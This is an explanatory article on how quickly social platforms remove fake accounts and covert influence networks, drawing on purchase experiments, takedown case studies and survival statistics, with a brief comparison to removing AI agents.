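# How long fake account networks survive on social platforms, and what that says about removing AI agents

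## What counts as removal, and how its speed is measured

Social media platforms forbid accounts that mislead people about who runs them, and they remove such accounts in large numbers. But they are often slow to do so, sometimes even after another company has investigated the accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published leads on covert influence networks, including Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of European news outlets. X and TikTok appear to have been slow to act on those leads, according to *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, a study from Stanford University's FSI research institute.

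AI systems can now run accounts too. If platforms take months to remove fake accounts they already know about, they might be as slow to remove an AI agent that misbehaves. The comparison is difficult because "removal" can mean ending one account, a whole network, or the effort behind the network, and published figures measure the time from different starting points.

### Accounts, agents and the people who run them

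An *inauthentic account* misleads others about who runs it or why. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes the case of "Alice Donovan", a persona invented by Russian military intelligence, which gave her Facebook and Twitter accounts and sent articles to news websites under her name. The definition applies whether a person or a program does the posting. A paid human commenter's account is inauthentic if it uses a stolen photograph, but an automated account need not be if it openly describes itself as automated. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) forbids invented personas that deceive others and automated accounts that break its developer rules. It allows clearly labelled parody accounts and lets one person hold up to ten accounts for different purposes.

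*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, or CIB, is Meta's name for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. In 2020, for example, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", ran a fake news outlet called PeaceData, whose invented editors recruited real freelance writers. Under Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, a network counts as CIB only if false identities are central to the operation and its operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the network primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since deleted that condition, so counts of CIB networks from before and after the change may not cover quite the same thing.

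A *scripted bot* is an account run by a program that follows fixed instructions. The simplest kind has no profile picture and no posts of its own, and only watches videos or reposts messages.

An *AI agent* is a system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or an account. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for the products it catalogues. The system must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It must be able to change things outside its conversation with the user, and it must cope with vague instructions and new tasks. Someone using a scripted bot to promote a shop must tell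 it which hashtag to search for and what to post under it, whereas an agent told to "find us customers" can work out both and try something else if the first attempt fails.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets an account or agent running. Alice Donovan's operator was Russian military intelligence, and the shop agent's operator is the shop's owner. The *model provider* is the company that runs the AI model and sells or gives access to it, such as OpenAI for GPT. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. An operator doesn't need a provider if it downloads an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run on their own computers without the developer's continuing consent. Scripted bots don't need a model provider either. An agent usually depends on several services, and the owner of any of them may be able to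 cut it off.

### The stages of a removal

Between the first violation and the disappearance of an account, a platform has to get through several steps. The accounts begin to break the rules. The platform detects them, either with its own systems or because an outsider reports them. It decides whether they break its rules and what penalty fits, and then it executes the decision. The total delay is the sum of the waits:

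total delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to execute

Suppose a fake account network starts posting on day 0. A researcher's report alerts the platform on day 60, and the platform decides to remove the accounts on day 75 and removes them on day 77. The network survives for 60 + 15 + 2 = 77 days. Halving the time to detection would shorten that by a month, compared with about a week for halving the time the platform takes to decide.

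Outsiders can seldom see how much of a removal delay comes before detection and how much comes after. A public database kept under European Union law gives the dates on which platforms say illegal posts went up and came down, while the platforms' own transparency reports generally give only the time from notice to action. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of record in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* and inferred that much of the delay comes before anyone has detected or flagged the post. This may not hold for fake accounts, and it does not excuse a platform that leaves accounts online after somebody has named them in public.

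At the decision stage, a platform may also choose a penalty short of removal. X may lock an account until its holder supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle, or it may keep the account's posts out of search results. It may also let someone who runs several accounts choose one to keep. An account penalized in these ways still exists and may soon post again, so only suspension or deletion counts as removal. Even after removal, an account's activity can remain on the platform. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* that fake engagement from deleted accounts stayed active on the Russian network VKontakte.

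A platform may remove a network all at once, as Meta does with hostile networks, instead of account by account. This makes it harder for the group to come back. But the accounts that investigators find first probably stay up longer, because investigators have to map the rest of the network before anyone acts. The date of an announcement is also a poor guide to the date of removal. TikTok reports a covert network only in the quarter in which it has finished the investigation, the removal and a post-mortem analysis.

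Many operations then return through new accounts, a stage called *reconstitution*. After Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, lost one of its Twitter personas, it acquired older accounts, gave them the same name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account." Meta continuously removes accounts connected to networks it has taken down, according to its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, and TikTok (2024) publishes a count of accounts it removed because they belonged to earlier networks trying to re-establish themselves. The sum restarts with each return, though detection may be faster the second time if the operator reuses old names or infrastructure.

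### Three clocks

Several quite different figures can be correct for the invented network. Suppose its operator bought accounts that were already 200 days old on day 0, and that after the takedown the same people returned with new accounts and kept posting until day 1,200.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag after notice | The researcher's report | Removal of the accounts | 17 days |
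| Account lifetime | Creation of the accounts | Removal of the accounts | 277 days |
| Operation lifetime | First known activity | Last known activity, across all accounts | 1,200 days |

Account lifetime falls to 77 days when measured from first activity instead of from creation. Researchers use both starting points because a platform usually shows when an account was created but not when it changed hands.

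News stories that say a network "persisted for years" are usually describing the operation, not its individual accounts. Secondary Infektion, a Russian campaign of fake stories and forged documents, lasted six years, according to the research firm Graphika. But its operators abandoned most of its social media accounts after a single post, Courthouse News reported. Deleting each of those accounts an hour after its post would hardly have shortened the campaign. Individual accounts can also last for years, but the length of an operation is not evidence that its accounts did.

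An operation's measured lifetime also depends on judging whether a returning network is still the same one. Nimmo and Hutchins treat an operation as new if it changes most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising accounts and other assets. By that rule, people with past links to the Internet Research Agency who set up in Ghana in 2020, with new offices, new websites and a local charity as cover, were running a new operation. Someone who cares mainly about the people involved could reasonably count it as a continuation, and would get a longer lifetime.

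Lag after notice is the closest measure of how fast an AI agent could be stopped once somebody has caught it misbehaving. Operation lifetime is relevant to whether the agent's operator could start another.

An account's last activity is also an unreliable sign of removal, because accounts can go quiet for reasons unrelated to enforcement. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of AI agents' accounts on the social network Moltbook, measures lifespan from an account's first observed action to its last. This shows when an agent stopped posting, but the account may still exist.

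### Half-life

Some researchers start with a set of accounts that they know to be fake and check at intervals how many are still online. They often summarise the result as a *half-life*, the time in which half of the identified accounts disappear. If S(t) is the share still online after t days and h is the half-life, then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

After one half-life half the accounts remain, after two a quarter, after three an eighth. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula round, so that a single check is enough to estimate h:

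h = t · ln 2 / (−ln S)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a share below one is negative.

Suppose a researcher identifies 200 fake accounts and finds 150 of them online 28 days later. S is 0.75, −ln S is about 0.288, and the half-life is h = 28 × 0.693 / 0.288, or roughly 67 days. At that rate, the platform removes about 1% of the surviving accounts each day and would leave about 31 of the 200 after 180 days. Truong and colleagues use a related measure, the mean time to removal, which under the same formula is about 1.44 times the half-life, or 97 days in this example.

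The researcher in the example observed the accounts for 28 days and calculated a half-life of 67 days. Any half-life longer than the observation period is an extrapolation, and it becomes very unstable when a platform removes few accounts. With two removals out of 200, the half-life would be more than five years; with one, it would be more than ten. With none, S equals 1, its logarithm is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay, Fredheim and colleagues, 2022) prints an infinity sign in that case. A half-life of several years from a one-month study is best read as a sign that the platform removed almost nothing that month.

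These calculations assume a constant removal rate, meaning that each surviving account faces the same chance of removal on any given day, however long it has lasted. Real collections of fake accounts are more mixed. Bay and colleagues describe cheap bots that sellers expect to lose fairly quickly, and elaborate "aged" accounts, partly under human control, that often stay online for years. Suppose the 50 accounts that vanished in the example were all cheap bots and the other 150 were aged accounts that the platform's filters never catch. After 180 days, all 150 would still be online, nearly five times the number predicted from the half-life. Truong and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their data on illegal posts, where the constant-rate curve fitted short delays reasonably well but underestimated the number of very long ones.

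The assumption also fails when a platform removes a network in one sweep. The platform removes no accounts for months and then removes all of them in one afternoon, so a half-life calculated the day before would be infinite. Half-lives suit accounts that a platform removes one at a time. Even then, a half-life applies to only one platform at one time, since removal rates vary by platform. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that they ranged from 4% to 96% of accounts.

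### Accounts that outlast the study

Most studies of fake accounts end before all the accounts have been removed. Statisticians call the missing information *censoring*, which here has nothing to do with suppressing speech. For the 150 survivors in the example, the researcher knows that each lasted at least 28 days, but not when, or whether, the platform later removed it. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021), a guide for medical researchers, calls this right censoring because the missing part is at the right-hand end of the timeline.

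A 28-day study should count the accounts still online at the end as lasting "28 days or more" and report the share that survived. Averaging only the lifetimes of the accounts that disappeared would give an answer below 28 days however lax the platform was, since the study could not observe any removal that took longer. Treating the survivors as if they had all disappeared on the last day is nearly as bad. If more than half the accounts are still online at the end, the study has no observed median lifetime, and a half-life can only be extrapolated.

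Periodic checks also make removal dates imprecise. A researcher who checks once a week knows only that an account disappeared between two checks, which is called interval censoring. The resulting error is minor when removal takes several months but serious for an account that lasted an afternoon.

The account lists that platforms publish after a takedown have the opposite weakness. Every listed account has a removal date, so none is censored, but the list leaves out any accounts the platform missed. Lifetimes calculated from it describe only the accounts that were caught and cannot show how many others were still running.

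## Experiments that buy fake engagement and time its removal

To learn how many inauthentic accounts a platform misses, researchers need a sample that they found without the platform's help, and they can get one by buying fake engagement. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command, has done this six times since 2019. Its researchers buy likes, comments, views and followers from companies that sell them openly on the web, then track the accounts that deliver them.

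### How the experiment works

The researchers open their own accounts and post something harmless. They buy engagement for those posts from several sellers and record which accounts deliver it. Over the next four to six weeks, they check how many of those accounts are still online and how much of the engagement remains. They then report a sample of the accounts to the platform, as any user could, and count how many disappear, usually within five days.

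The posts in these experiments have to be dull. In the first round of the experiment in *Falling Behind*, Bay and Fredheim (2019) ordered comments such as "Hello!" and "Thank you!", partly to avoid influencing real conversations and partly so that nobody would notice and report them.

An account that delivers a purchased like has almost certainly broken the platform's rules, so researchers don't have to guess from its profile whether it is inauthentic. But it may not be a bot. In *Social Media Manipulation 2020*, Bay, Dek and colleagues (2020) bought engagement on two US senators' Facebook posts and concluded that most of the accounts delivering it belonged to real people who did such tasks for money. Another limit is that on YouTube and TikTok the researchers could usually identify only the accounts that left comments.

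These experiments time each account from when it delivers its order, however old the account is by then. The results therefore leave out accounts that a platform blocks before they deliver any orders, which can be a large share. In 2019 Facebook suspended 80% of the accounts that Bay and Fredheim set up themselves, but in six weeks it removed only 21% of the sellers' accounts. This difference may explain why platforms can truthfully report blocking millions of fake accounts while the sellers stay in business.

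### Half-lives from 2019 to 2024

Bay and Fredheim bought fake engagement from 16 sellers for €300 and traced it to 18,739 accounts. After six weeks, Twitter (now X) had removed 35% of the traced accounts on its platform, Facebook 21% and Instagram 14%. At a constant removal rate, those shares correspond to half-lives of 68, 124 and 193 days. Bay and colleagues list the same values for 2019 in their report on the 2021 round.

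In that report's comparison of the first three rounds, Facebook's half-life was 124 days in 2019, 647 in 2020 and 437 in 2021. Twitter's was 68, 41 and 25 days in the same years. YouTube had no measurable half-life in 2021 because it removed none of the accounts the researchers were following.

The 647 is probably a misprint. Bay and colleagues' original report on the 2020 round gave Facebook's half-life as 147 days and the average for Facebook, Twitter and Instagram as 118 days, which is consistent only with the lower number. The later report describes Facebook's 437 days as an improvement on 2020, but if the 2020 figure was 147, Facebook had become much slower at removal.

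The centre stopped publishing half-lives after 2021 and gave only the share of accounts removed. Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, spent €168 in 2022 and traced 6,564 accounts. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €58, and they published the four-week removal rates for both years. We converted those rates into half-lives in the last two columns below.

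| Half-life in days | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter) | 68 | 41 | 25 | 64 | 28 |
| Facebook | 124 | 147 | 437 | about 1,900 | 67 |
| Instagram | 193 | 165 | 251 | about 310 | about 180 |
| TikTok | – | – | 999 | about 150 | about 640 |
| YouTube | – | – | no removals | no removals | about 960 |
| VKontakte | – | – | 16 | 28 | about 960 |

Twitter's steady improvement ended in 2022, when its removal rate fell from 55% to 26%. VKontakte's rate fell further, from 71% in 2021 to 50% in 2022 and 2% in 2024. Some of these changes may come from the choice of sellers, since some may supply accounts that are easier or harder to detect. The researchers used three Russian companies in 2021, added one Indian and one Nigerian company in 2022, and included American, British and Italian ones in 2024.

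### The 2025 round

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran the latest round between September and November 2025, and added Bluesky to the six platforms above. They opened 28 accounts and published 126 posts, some of them written and posted by an automated AI system. They then ordered fake engagement from ten sellers and received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. They traced 30,011 different accounts, more than in any earlier round.

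The reported cost of the main experiment is €252, but the summary gives the same figure for a separate test with paid advertisements, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. It therefore isn't clear what the main experiment cost, though this doesn't affect the removal figures.

| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Half-life in days (our calculation) | Engagement left after four weeks | Price of one account, euro cents |
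|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 8 | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 14 | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 30 | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 30 | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 49 | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 98 | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 594 | 83% or 68% | 7.2 |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say in their summary that X removed only about half of the accounts, which would give the accounts a half-life of 35 days instead of 14. The body of their report gives 82%, which is more likely to be right because the seven platforms average the reported 50.4% only with that figure.

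They present that average as a large improvement on earlier rounds, which they put at about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. The centre's earlier reports gave 25%, 16% and 15% for those years. The lower figures match what you get by adding the rates of the six platforms tested then and dividing by seven, as if Bluesky had taken part and removed nothing (our calculation). Even the original 25% looks slightly high, since the six published rates for 2021 average about 23%.

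Even without the error, average removal rose from about 15% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, although the platforms had five weeks to act in 2025 instead of four. But about 70% of the rise on the six older platforms came from VKontakte and YouTube, which had each removed only 2% the year before, while TikTok's rate barely changed.

Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. VKontakte changes the profile picture on a deleted user's comments (Bay et al., 2021), but a reader scrolling past still sees the inflated count.

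The engagement figures also understate how much the platforms removed, because sellers top up orders that shrink. In 2020, Bay and colleagues watched fake engagement on Facebook fall for about two weeks and then recover as sellers replaced it. A count at four weeks is therefore the original order minus removals plus replacements.

The 2025 report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gives two figures for the share of fake engagement that remained on TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in the table. The text groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms, which fits the higher figure but doesn't prove the table wrong. Either figure would be an improvement on 2024, when 99.85% remained.

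The researchers treat a high account price as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts hard to create. VKontakte had the most expensive accounts and the highest removal rate, which fits the idea that platforms that make fake accounts hard to create also remove more of them. X does not fit this pattern, because it removed 82% of the accounts even though a seller could replace each one for little more than a cent. Price seems to be a better guide to how hard an account is to create than to how long it will last.

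Comparing prices between years is even harder because the centre changed its method. It used average prices in 2021, the lowest available prices in 2022, and averages again in 2025. Between 2021 and 2022, Facebook went from having the cheapest accounts to having the most expensive.

### What happened when the researchers reported accounts

The removal rates above reflect both the time a platform takes to find an account and the time it takes to act on it. The reporting test comes closer to measuring only the time to act, because the researchers give the platform a list of accounts they have seen delivering paid engagement.

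For years, reporting fake accounts rarely got them removed. In 2019, 18 of the 400 accounts that Bay and Fredheim reported had disappeared after three weeks. In 2020 the researchers shortened the wait to five days, and 17 of 499 reported accounts had disappeared by then. When a platform replied, it told the researchers that the account had not broken its rules. No platform removed more than 10% of the reported accounts within five days in 2021, 3% in 2022 or 6% in 2024.

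The platforms did better in 2025, but none removed more than a quarter. Facebook came closest, followed by Bluesky. X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%, although these two had removed the most accounts without any reports.

Some accounts would have disappeared during those five days without any reports. With a half-life of 49 days, Facebook would be expected to remove about 7% of its surviving accounts in that time, so a loss of nearly a quarter suggests that the reports helped. X should have lost about 22% and VKontakte about 37% (our calculation), but they lost far fewer. Most likely, their automatic systems had already caught the accounts they could recognise, and a report from one user did not trigger another check of the rest.

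The platforms' description of their procedures supports this. They told Fredheim and colleagues that they tend to wait until the number of reports about an account reaches a threshold. That may be a reasonable way to ration moderators' time, especially if many reports are mistaken or malicious. But it means the test measures the response to a single complaint from a stranger, and a platform may respond differently to a source it trusts.

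In 2025, after their experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues contacted all the platforms, and only TikTok agreed to discuss the results. They gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, and the fake engagement on those posts disappeared. The fake engagement on the posts they had not shared remained. TikTok was evidently able to remove the material once someone at the company had been shown it, but it didn't use the sample to find the rest.

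### Why the long half-lives are fragile

TikTok's half-life of 999 days in 2021 comes from only 52 accounts, which Bay and colleagues tracked for four weeks. The formula gives 999 days if TikTok removed exactly one of them, and a second removal would have cut the half-life to 495 days. The study tracked just 12 accounts on YouTube. Facebook's half-life of 437 days fits 17 removals among 391 accounts, and ten more would have cut it to 271 days (our calculations).

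A larger sample reduces the influence of any single account, but it can't show what happens after the researchers stop looking. The 2025 estimate for TikTok is 17 times as long as the observation period, so it depends on TikTok continuing to remove accounts at the same slow rate for well over a year.

The short half-lives also depend on the assumption that platforms remove accounts at a constant rate. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked the accounts only once, five weeks after the purchase. X may have removed most of the 82% of accounts it took down in the first few days and then almost stopped. In that case, half the accounts would have disappeared well before day 14, and the accounts still up after five weeks could last for years.

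The centre has tested such extrapolations, almost by accident. In 2024, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted how many of the accounts the centre had reported in 2022 were still active. The table compares their results with the predictions we calculated for 22 months, using the removal rates from the four weeks of monitoring in 2022.

| Platform | Removed in four weeks, 2022 | Predicted to remain in 2024 | Still active in 2024 |
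|---|---|---|---|
| X | 26% | under 0.1% | 11% |
| VKontakte | 50% | practically none | 54–67% |
| Instagram | 6% | 23% | 54–67% |
| Facebook | 1% | 79% | 54–67% |
| TikTok | 12% | 5% | 82–95% |
| YouTube | 0% | 100% | 82–95% |

The researchers predicted one range for VKontakte, Instagram and Facebook, and another for TikTok and YouTube, but they were badly wrong about VKontakte and TikTok. VKontakte had removed half of the accounts in a month, yet more than half of the accounts the researchers then reported were still active almost two years later. Bay and colleagues had seen the start of this pattern in 2021, when VKontakte removed many accounts quickly and then few more.

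The researchers could only report accounts that were still online, so the reported accounts were not a random sample of the original ones. This would make no difference if the removal rate were constant, but accounts that survived the first month seem much less likely to be removed afterward.

Extrapolating over a few months can work better. Early in 2022, Twitter told Bay and colleagues that 90% of the accounts from the previous autumn's purchases were gone. A half-life of 25 days predicts about 92% after three months. These half-lives are reasonable for comparing how quickly platforms remove the easy cases, but poor for estimating when the last accounts will go.

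### Small purchases and large operations

Platforms object that the experiments are too small to test their defences. Their representatives told Bay and colleagues that they prioritise content likely to reach many people or cause harm, and that small-scale manipulation falls below their thresholds. They said their systems would catch larger purchases. They also pointed out that outsiders can't tell how much a platform has limited the reach of the fake activity it leaves online.

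Bay and colleagues concede that they can't manipulate a live political debate, or buy engagement on a huge scale, without doing the kind of harm they want to prevent. But they reply that manipulators have adapted to the thresholds by spreading their work over more accounts, more messages and a longer time. They also argue that cheap commercial bots should be easy to catch, and that governments use many of the same techniques and sometimes the same sellers. A platform that misses these bots is unlikely to catch more sophisticated manipulation automatically.

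I would put more weight on another fact from the first round.

The accounts that served Bay and Fredheim in 2019 also worked for other customers, and had engaged with 721 political pages and 52 government pages. Even if the experiment was small, the platforms could use all of that other activity to identify the accounts, yet most stayed online. X removed half of the accounts in 2024, when the researchers spent only €58, so platforms can detect small purchases.

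The objection about high-impact content is harder to dismiss. Bay and colleagues came closest to testing it in 2020, when Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy let them buy engagement on old, apolitical posts in the week before the US presidential election. The sellers delivered about as quickly and completely as they did for ordinary accounts, but reporting worked better on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram removed 16 of 40 reported accounts within five days, compared with 1 of 100 in the main experiment, and Facebook removed 10 of 60, compared with 9 of 100. Twitter's response hardly changed. The samples were small and the researchers could not rule out other explanations, but platforms may well examine reports involving prominent politicians more closely.

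The experiments are most useful for comparing platforms within a single round, because the same researchers place similar orders at about the same time. The gap between 4% on TikTok and 96% on VKontakte is too wide to be chance, although sellers may use better accounts on some platforms than on others. Changes over time are also informative if they are too large for a change of seller to plausibly explain.

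None of the rounds measured a state operation. A government can afford aged accounts run by people, which should last longer than cheap bots. But its network may attract a platform's investigators, who have little reason to spend much time on a few hundred bought likes. The purchase experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

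## What platforms do once someone else has named the accounts

State-backed networks attract investigators, some of whom work for rival companies or research groups that publish their findings. Once the account names are public, the only remaining delay is the time the platform takes to check them, decide and act. In the purchase experiments, platforms mostly ignored reports from ordinary users, but they should be more likely to act on a list from Meta's security team.

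### Ninety accounts on X

On 30 November 2023 Meta announced that it had taken down networks run from China, Russia and Iran, and it named 90 X accounts that belonged to them: 85 Chinese, three Iranian and two Russian. Most of the Chinese accounts posed as North Americans, apparently using photographs stolen from LinkedIn, and they often repeated one another. Twelve posted almost the same complaint about tariffs within six weeks. A Stanford Internet Observatory study, published by Stanford FSI, tracked what X did next.

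| Date | Days since Meta named the accounts | Still active, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | 0 | 90 |
| 16 February 2024 | 78 | 86 |
| About 28 February 2024 | 90 | 5 |
| 25 April 2024 | 147 | 5 |

On 16 February the Washington Post reported that the accounts were still on X. About 12 days later, X suspended 81 of them. A half-life calculated on the day of the article would have been more than three years, but 94% of the accounts were gone within two weeks.

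X needed at most 12 days to check and suspend 81 accounts once it started, and nobody seems to have been working on the list during the 78 days before that. The timing alone doesn't prove that the article caused the suspensions. But the article focused on China, and at least 80 of the 81 accounts were Chinese, while all three Iranian accounts were still active in April.

The Stanford researchers also found 21 accounts that Meta had not listed but that seemed to belong to the Chinese network. One claimed to be in Nashville, Arkansas, a town of about 4,000 people, as did nine of the listed accounts. X suspended 11 of the 21 at around the same time as the listed ones and left the other ten running. X removed 84 of the 85 Chinese accounts on Meta's list but, if the researchers were right about all 21, only about half of the unlisted ones they found.

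The Post did its own count of all 150 X accounts that Meta had named during 2023 and found that X still hosted 136, including a Turkish account with more than a million followers, according to its article as reprinted by the Press Herald. Excluding the 90 accounts from November leaves about 60 from earlier reports, and roughly 50 of those were still up after five to nine months. These figures are approximate because the subtraction combines two separate analyses. A platform working through a backlog should have cleared most of its oldest cases by then.

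In April 2023, US prosecutors accused a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security of running covert propaganda. Their criminal complaint quoted tweets from an account that the Post also found was still on X ten months later.

### One list, sixteen platforms

Meta's August 2023 report named accounts and web domains belonging to several covert networks across 16 platforms. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research team at the German Marshall Fund, checked the accounts one week later. Eleven platforms had removed nothing. X had removed 10% of its 48 listed accounts, Medium 40% of its 50, and TikTok 62%. Reddit, which had the most listed accounts (62), had removed 95%.

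I wouldn't read much into a zero from a site such as SoundCloud, because a week is a short time and many of the 11 inactive platforms hosted only a handful of the accounts, most with small audiences. Reddit's result is more useful because it suggests that a platform could confirm within days most of what Meta had published, if it looked.

TikTok's 62% is due in large part to questions from a newspaper. It removed 284 accounts after The Guardian asked what it planned to do about them, according to *Can TikTok alone tackle CCP-linked information ops?*, a commentary in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The institute had published evidence about the same Chinese operation that April, and some of the accounts it identified were still on TikTok. TikTok also left up three accounts from Meta's report that belonged to Turkish campaigns, which The Guardian had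 not asked about. X did something similar with the Iranian accounts six months later.

### Impersonators on TikTok

TikTok has been much faster with accounts that pretend to belong to politicians. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections, looks for accounts that falsely present themselves as a candidate's or party's official page. For elections in 2024 and 2025, it found 735 such accounts, with more than six million followers between them (*Access or Exit Democracy?*, 2025). TikTok removed 78.9% after receiving the reports and disputed that the others had broken its rules.

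The overall figure doesn't show how quickly platforms acted, but one of the Romanian cases does. On 4 December 2024, four days before the planned second round of the presidential election, Democracy Reporting International sent TikTok a list of 48 accounts, most of them promoting the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. TikTok had removed 42 of them by the next day. The accounts were in a sense replacements, as the organisation's *Skirting the Rules* describes. TikTok had just removed 41 of the 47 accounts on an earlier list, and all 48 had appeared in the six days since.

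The six surviving accounts included the two with the most followers on the list, 38,600 and 32,300. TikTok may have been reluctant to remove popular accounts, or real supporters may have run these two. A third surviving account had paid for political advertisements, which TikTok bans.

In the repeat election of 2025, TikTok removed 184 of the 205 accounts that Democracy Reporting International reported. The organisation's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* praises that response but criticises the platform for waiting for reports before acting. That criticism is weakened a little by the fact that 118 of the 323 accounts the organisation identified over five weeks had disappeared before it reported any. Some owners may have closed their own accounts, but TikTok probably removed a fair number without outside help.

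These cases were easier than Meta's lists because a reviewer can see from a profile that an account is posing as a candidate, without having to establish who runs it or from which country. TikTok also had a strong reason to hurry, since the European Commission had asked it on 29 November for information about its role in the Romanian election.

Platforms don't always respond quickly, even to obvious impersonation. In 2025 the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita reported 58 fraudulent Facebook posts from pages that posed as public transport services to get people's card details. A week later, more than 93% of the posts were still accessible, according to Democracy Reporting International.

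### An operation that everyone recognises

*Matryoshka*, also called Operation Overload, is a pro-Russian operation that posts fake news videos under the logos of real broadcasters. Researchers have tracked it publicly since 2024. It is a looser test than Meta's lists because researchers have described how the operation behaves but have not necessarily reported each new account, so X has to recognise the accounts from that description.

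The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London non-profit, collected 135 items that Operation Overload had posted on X between January and March 2025. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) reports that about 80% were still available in early May. A quarter later, X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, while TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90%, according to ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). ISD suggests that the platforms had become more aware of the operation, or that its methods had become crude enough to trigger automatic filters.

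These are counts of posts, so they don't show how many accounts survived. They probably understate X's removals in the first quarter, because X deleted some posts before the analysts could record them. The improvement is still too large to dismiss.

The Matryoshka operation stayed on X. Between 24 June and 1 September 2026, ISD found 269 of its posts there about German state and local elections, and the campaign was still running when Maristany de las Casas (2026) described it in *An old dog with no new tricks*. The operation posted only on weekdays. A typical post had one sentence of text, a fake news clip and a long string of tagged media organisations.

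Nazari and Smirnova measured the delay in days in an August 2026 test that followed six videos about the coming Swedish election (*Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*).

- **18 August:** the operation posts the videos.
- **19 August:** the monitoring group Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster expose them.
- **22 August:** the researchers report them to X as illegal impersonation, through the channel that EU law requires.
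- **23 August:** X declines, saying that the material is not subject to removal under Swedish rules on scams and fraud.
- **24 August:** X removes it anyway.

X therefore removed the accounts about two days after formal notice and five days after public exposure, far faster than in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows why it reversed its refusal. X had responded about fraud when the complaint was about impersonation, so a second reviewer may simply have applied X's own rules. The researchers had also alerted the European Commission and the Swedish regulator.

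Two days was still too slow to make much difference. Maristany de las Casas recorded one Matryoshka post rising from nine views to 114,600 within minutes, with nearly all of the increase probably fake. The accounts typically publish or amplify one item and then go dormant, so the operator loses little when X removes one a week later. In the German campaign, Nazari and Smirnova found that X restricted some of the accounts that amplified the videos but did not consistently remove those that had posted them.

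They cite Bluesky as proof that a platform can do better, since it now generally removes the operation's posts before many people see them. The operators may have adapted. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) describes a campaign, which researchers link to Matryoshka, that hijacked hundreds of real Bluesky accounts, many of them belonging to journalists and academics. Bluesky can't delete a hijacked account as freely as a fake one, because the real owner will want it back.

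### A tip from an AI company

Model providers now find some of these networks first, because the operators use the providers' models to write the posts. On 10 June 2026 (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, 2026), OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT users in China who were writing posts for X accounts that posed as Americans. The posts blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. In late August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about AI and energy (Nitzberg, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, 2026).

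The two companies seem to have described some of the same accounts. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who led research at the Stanford Internet Observatory and has seen many such takedowns, finds it remarkable that the two announcements came nearly three months apart.

I would not treat those three months as the time X took to remove the accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows screenshots of the X accounts but gives no full list, so X had less information to work from than Meta gave it in 2023. X had also suspended one related set of accounts on its own before OpenAI published. An announcement in August doesn't establish when the removals happened. DiResta points out that X only implied that it had taken the accounts down, and didn't explain what the other 199,800 were doing.

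### Disagreement, patience or neglect

A platform can have legitimate reasons for leaving a named account online. Stanford FSI says X and TikTok may have disagreed with Meta's findings, failed to confirm them, or acted in a way outsiders can't see, such as by limiting an account's reach. Investigators may also leave a network running while they map the rest of it.

Confirming that the named accounts belong to a fake network is difficult. DiResta explains that platforms identify networks partly from internet addresses, login patterns and device information. Meta's evidence of that kind concerns accounts on Facebook and Instagram, so X would have had to look for matching signs in its own records. But X had those records all along, and in February 2024 the check took no more than 12 days.

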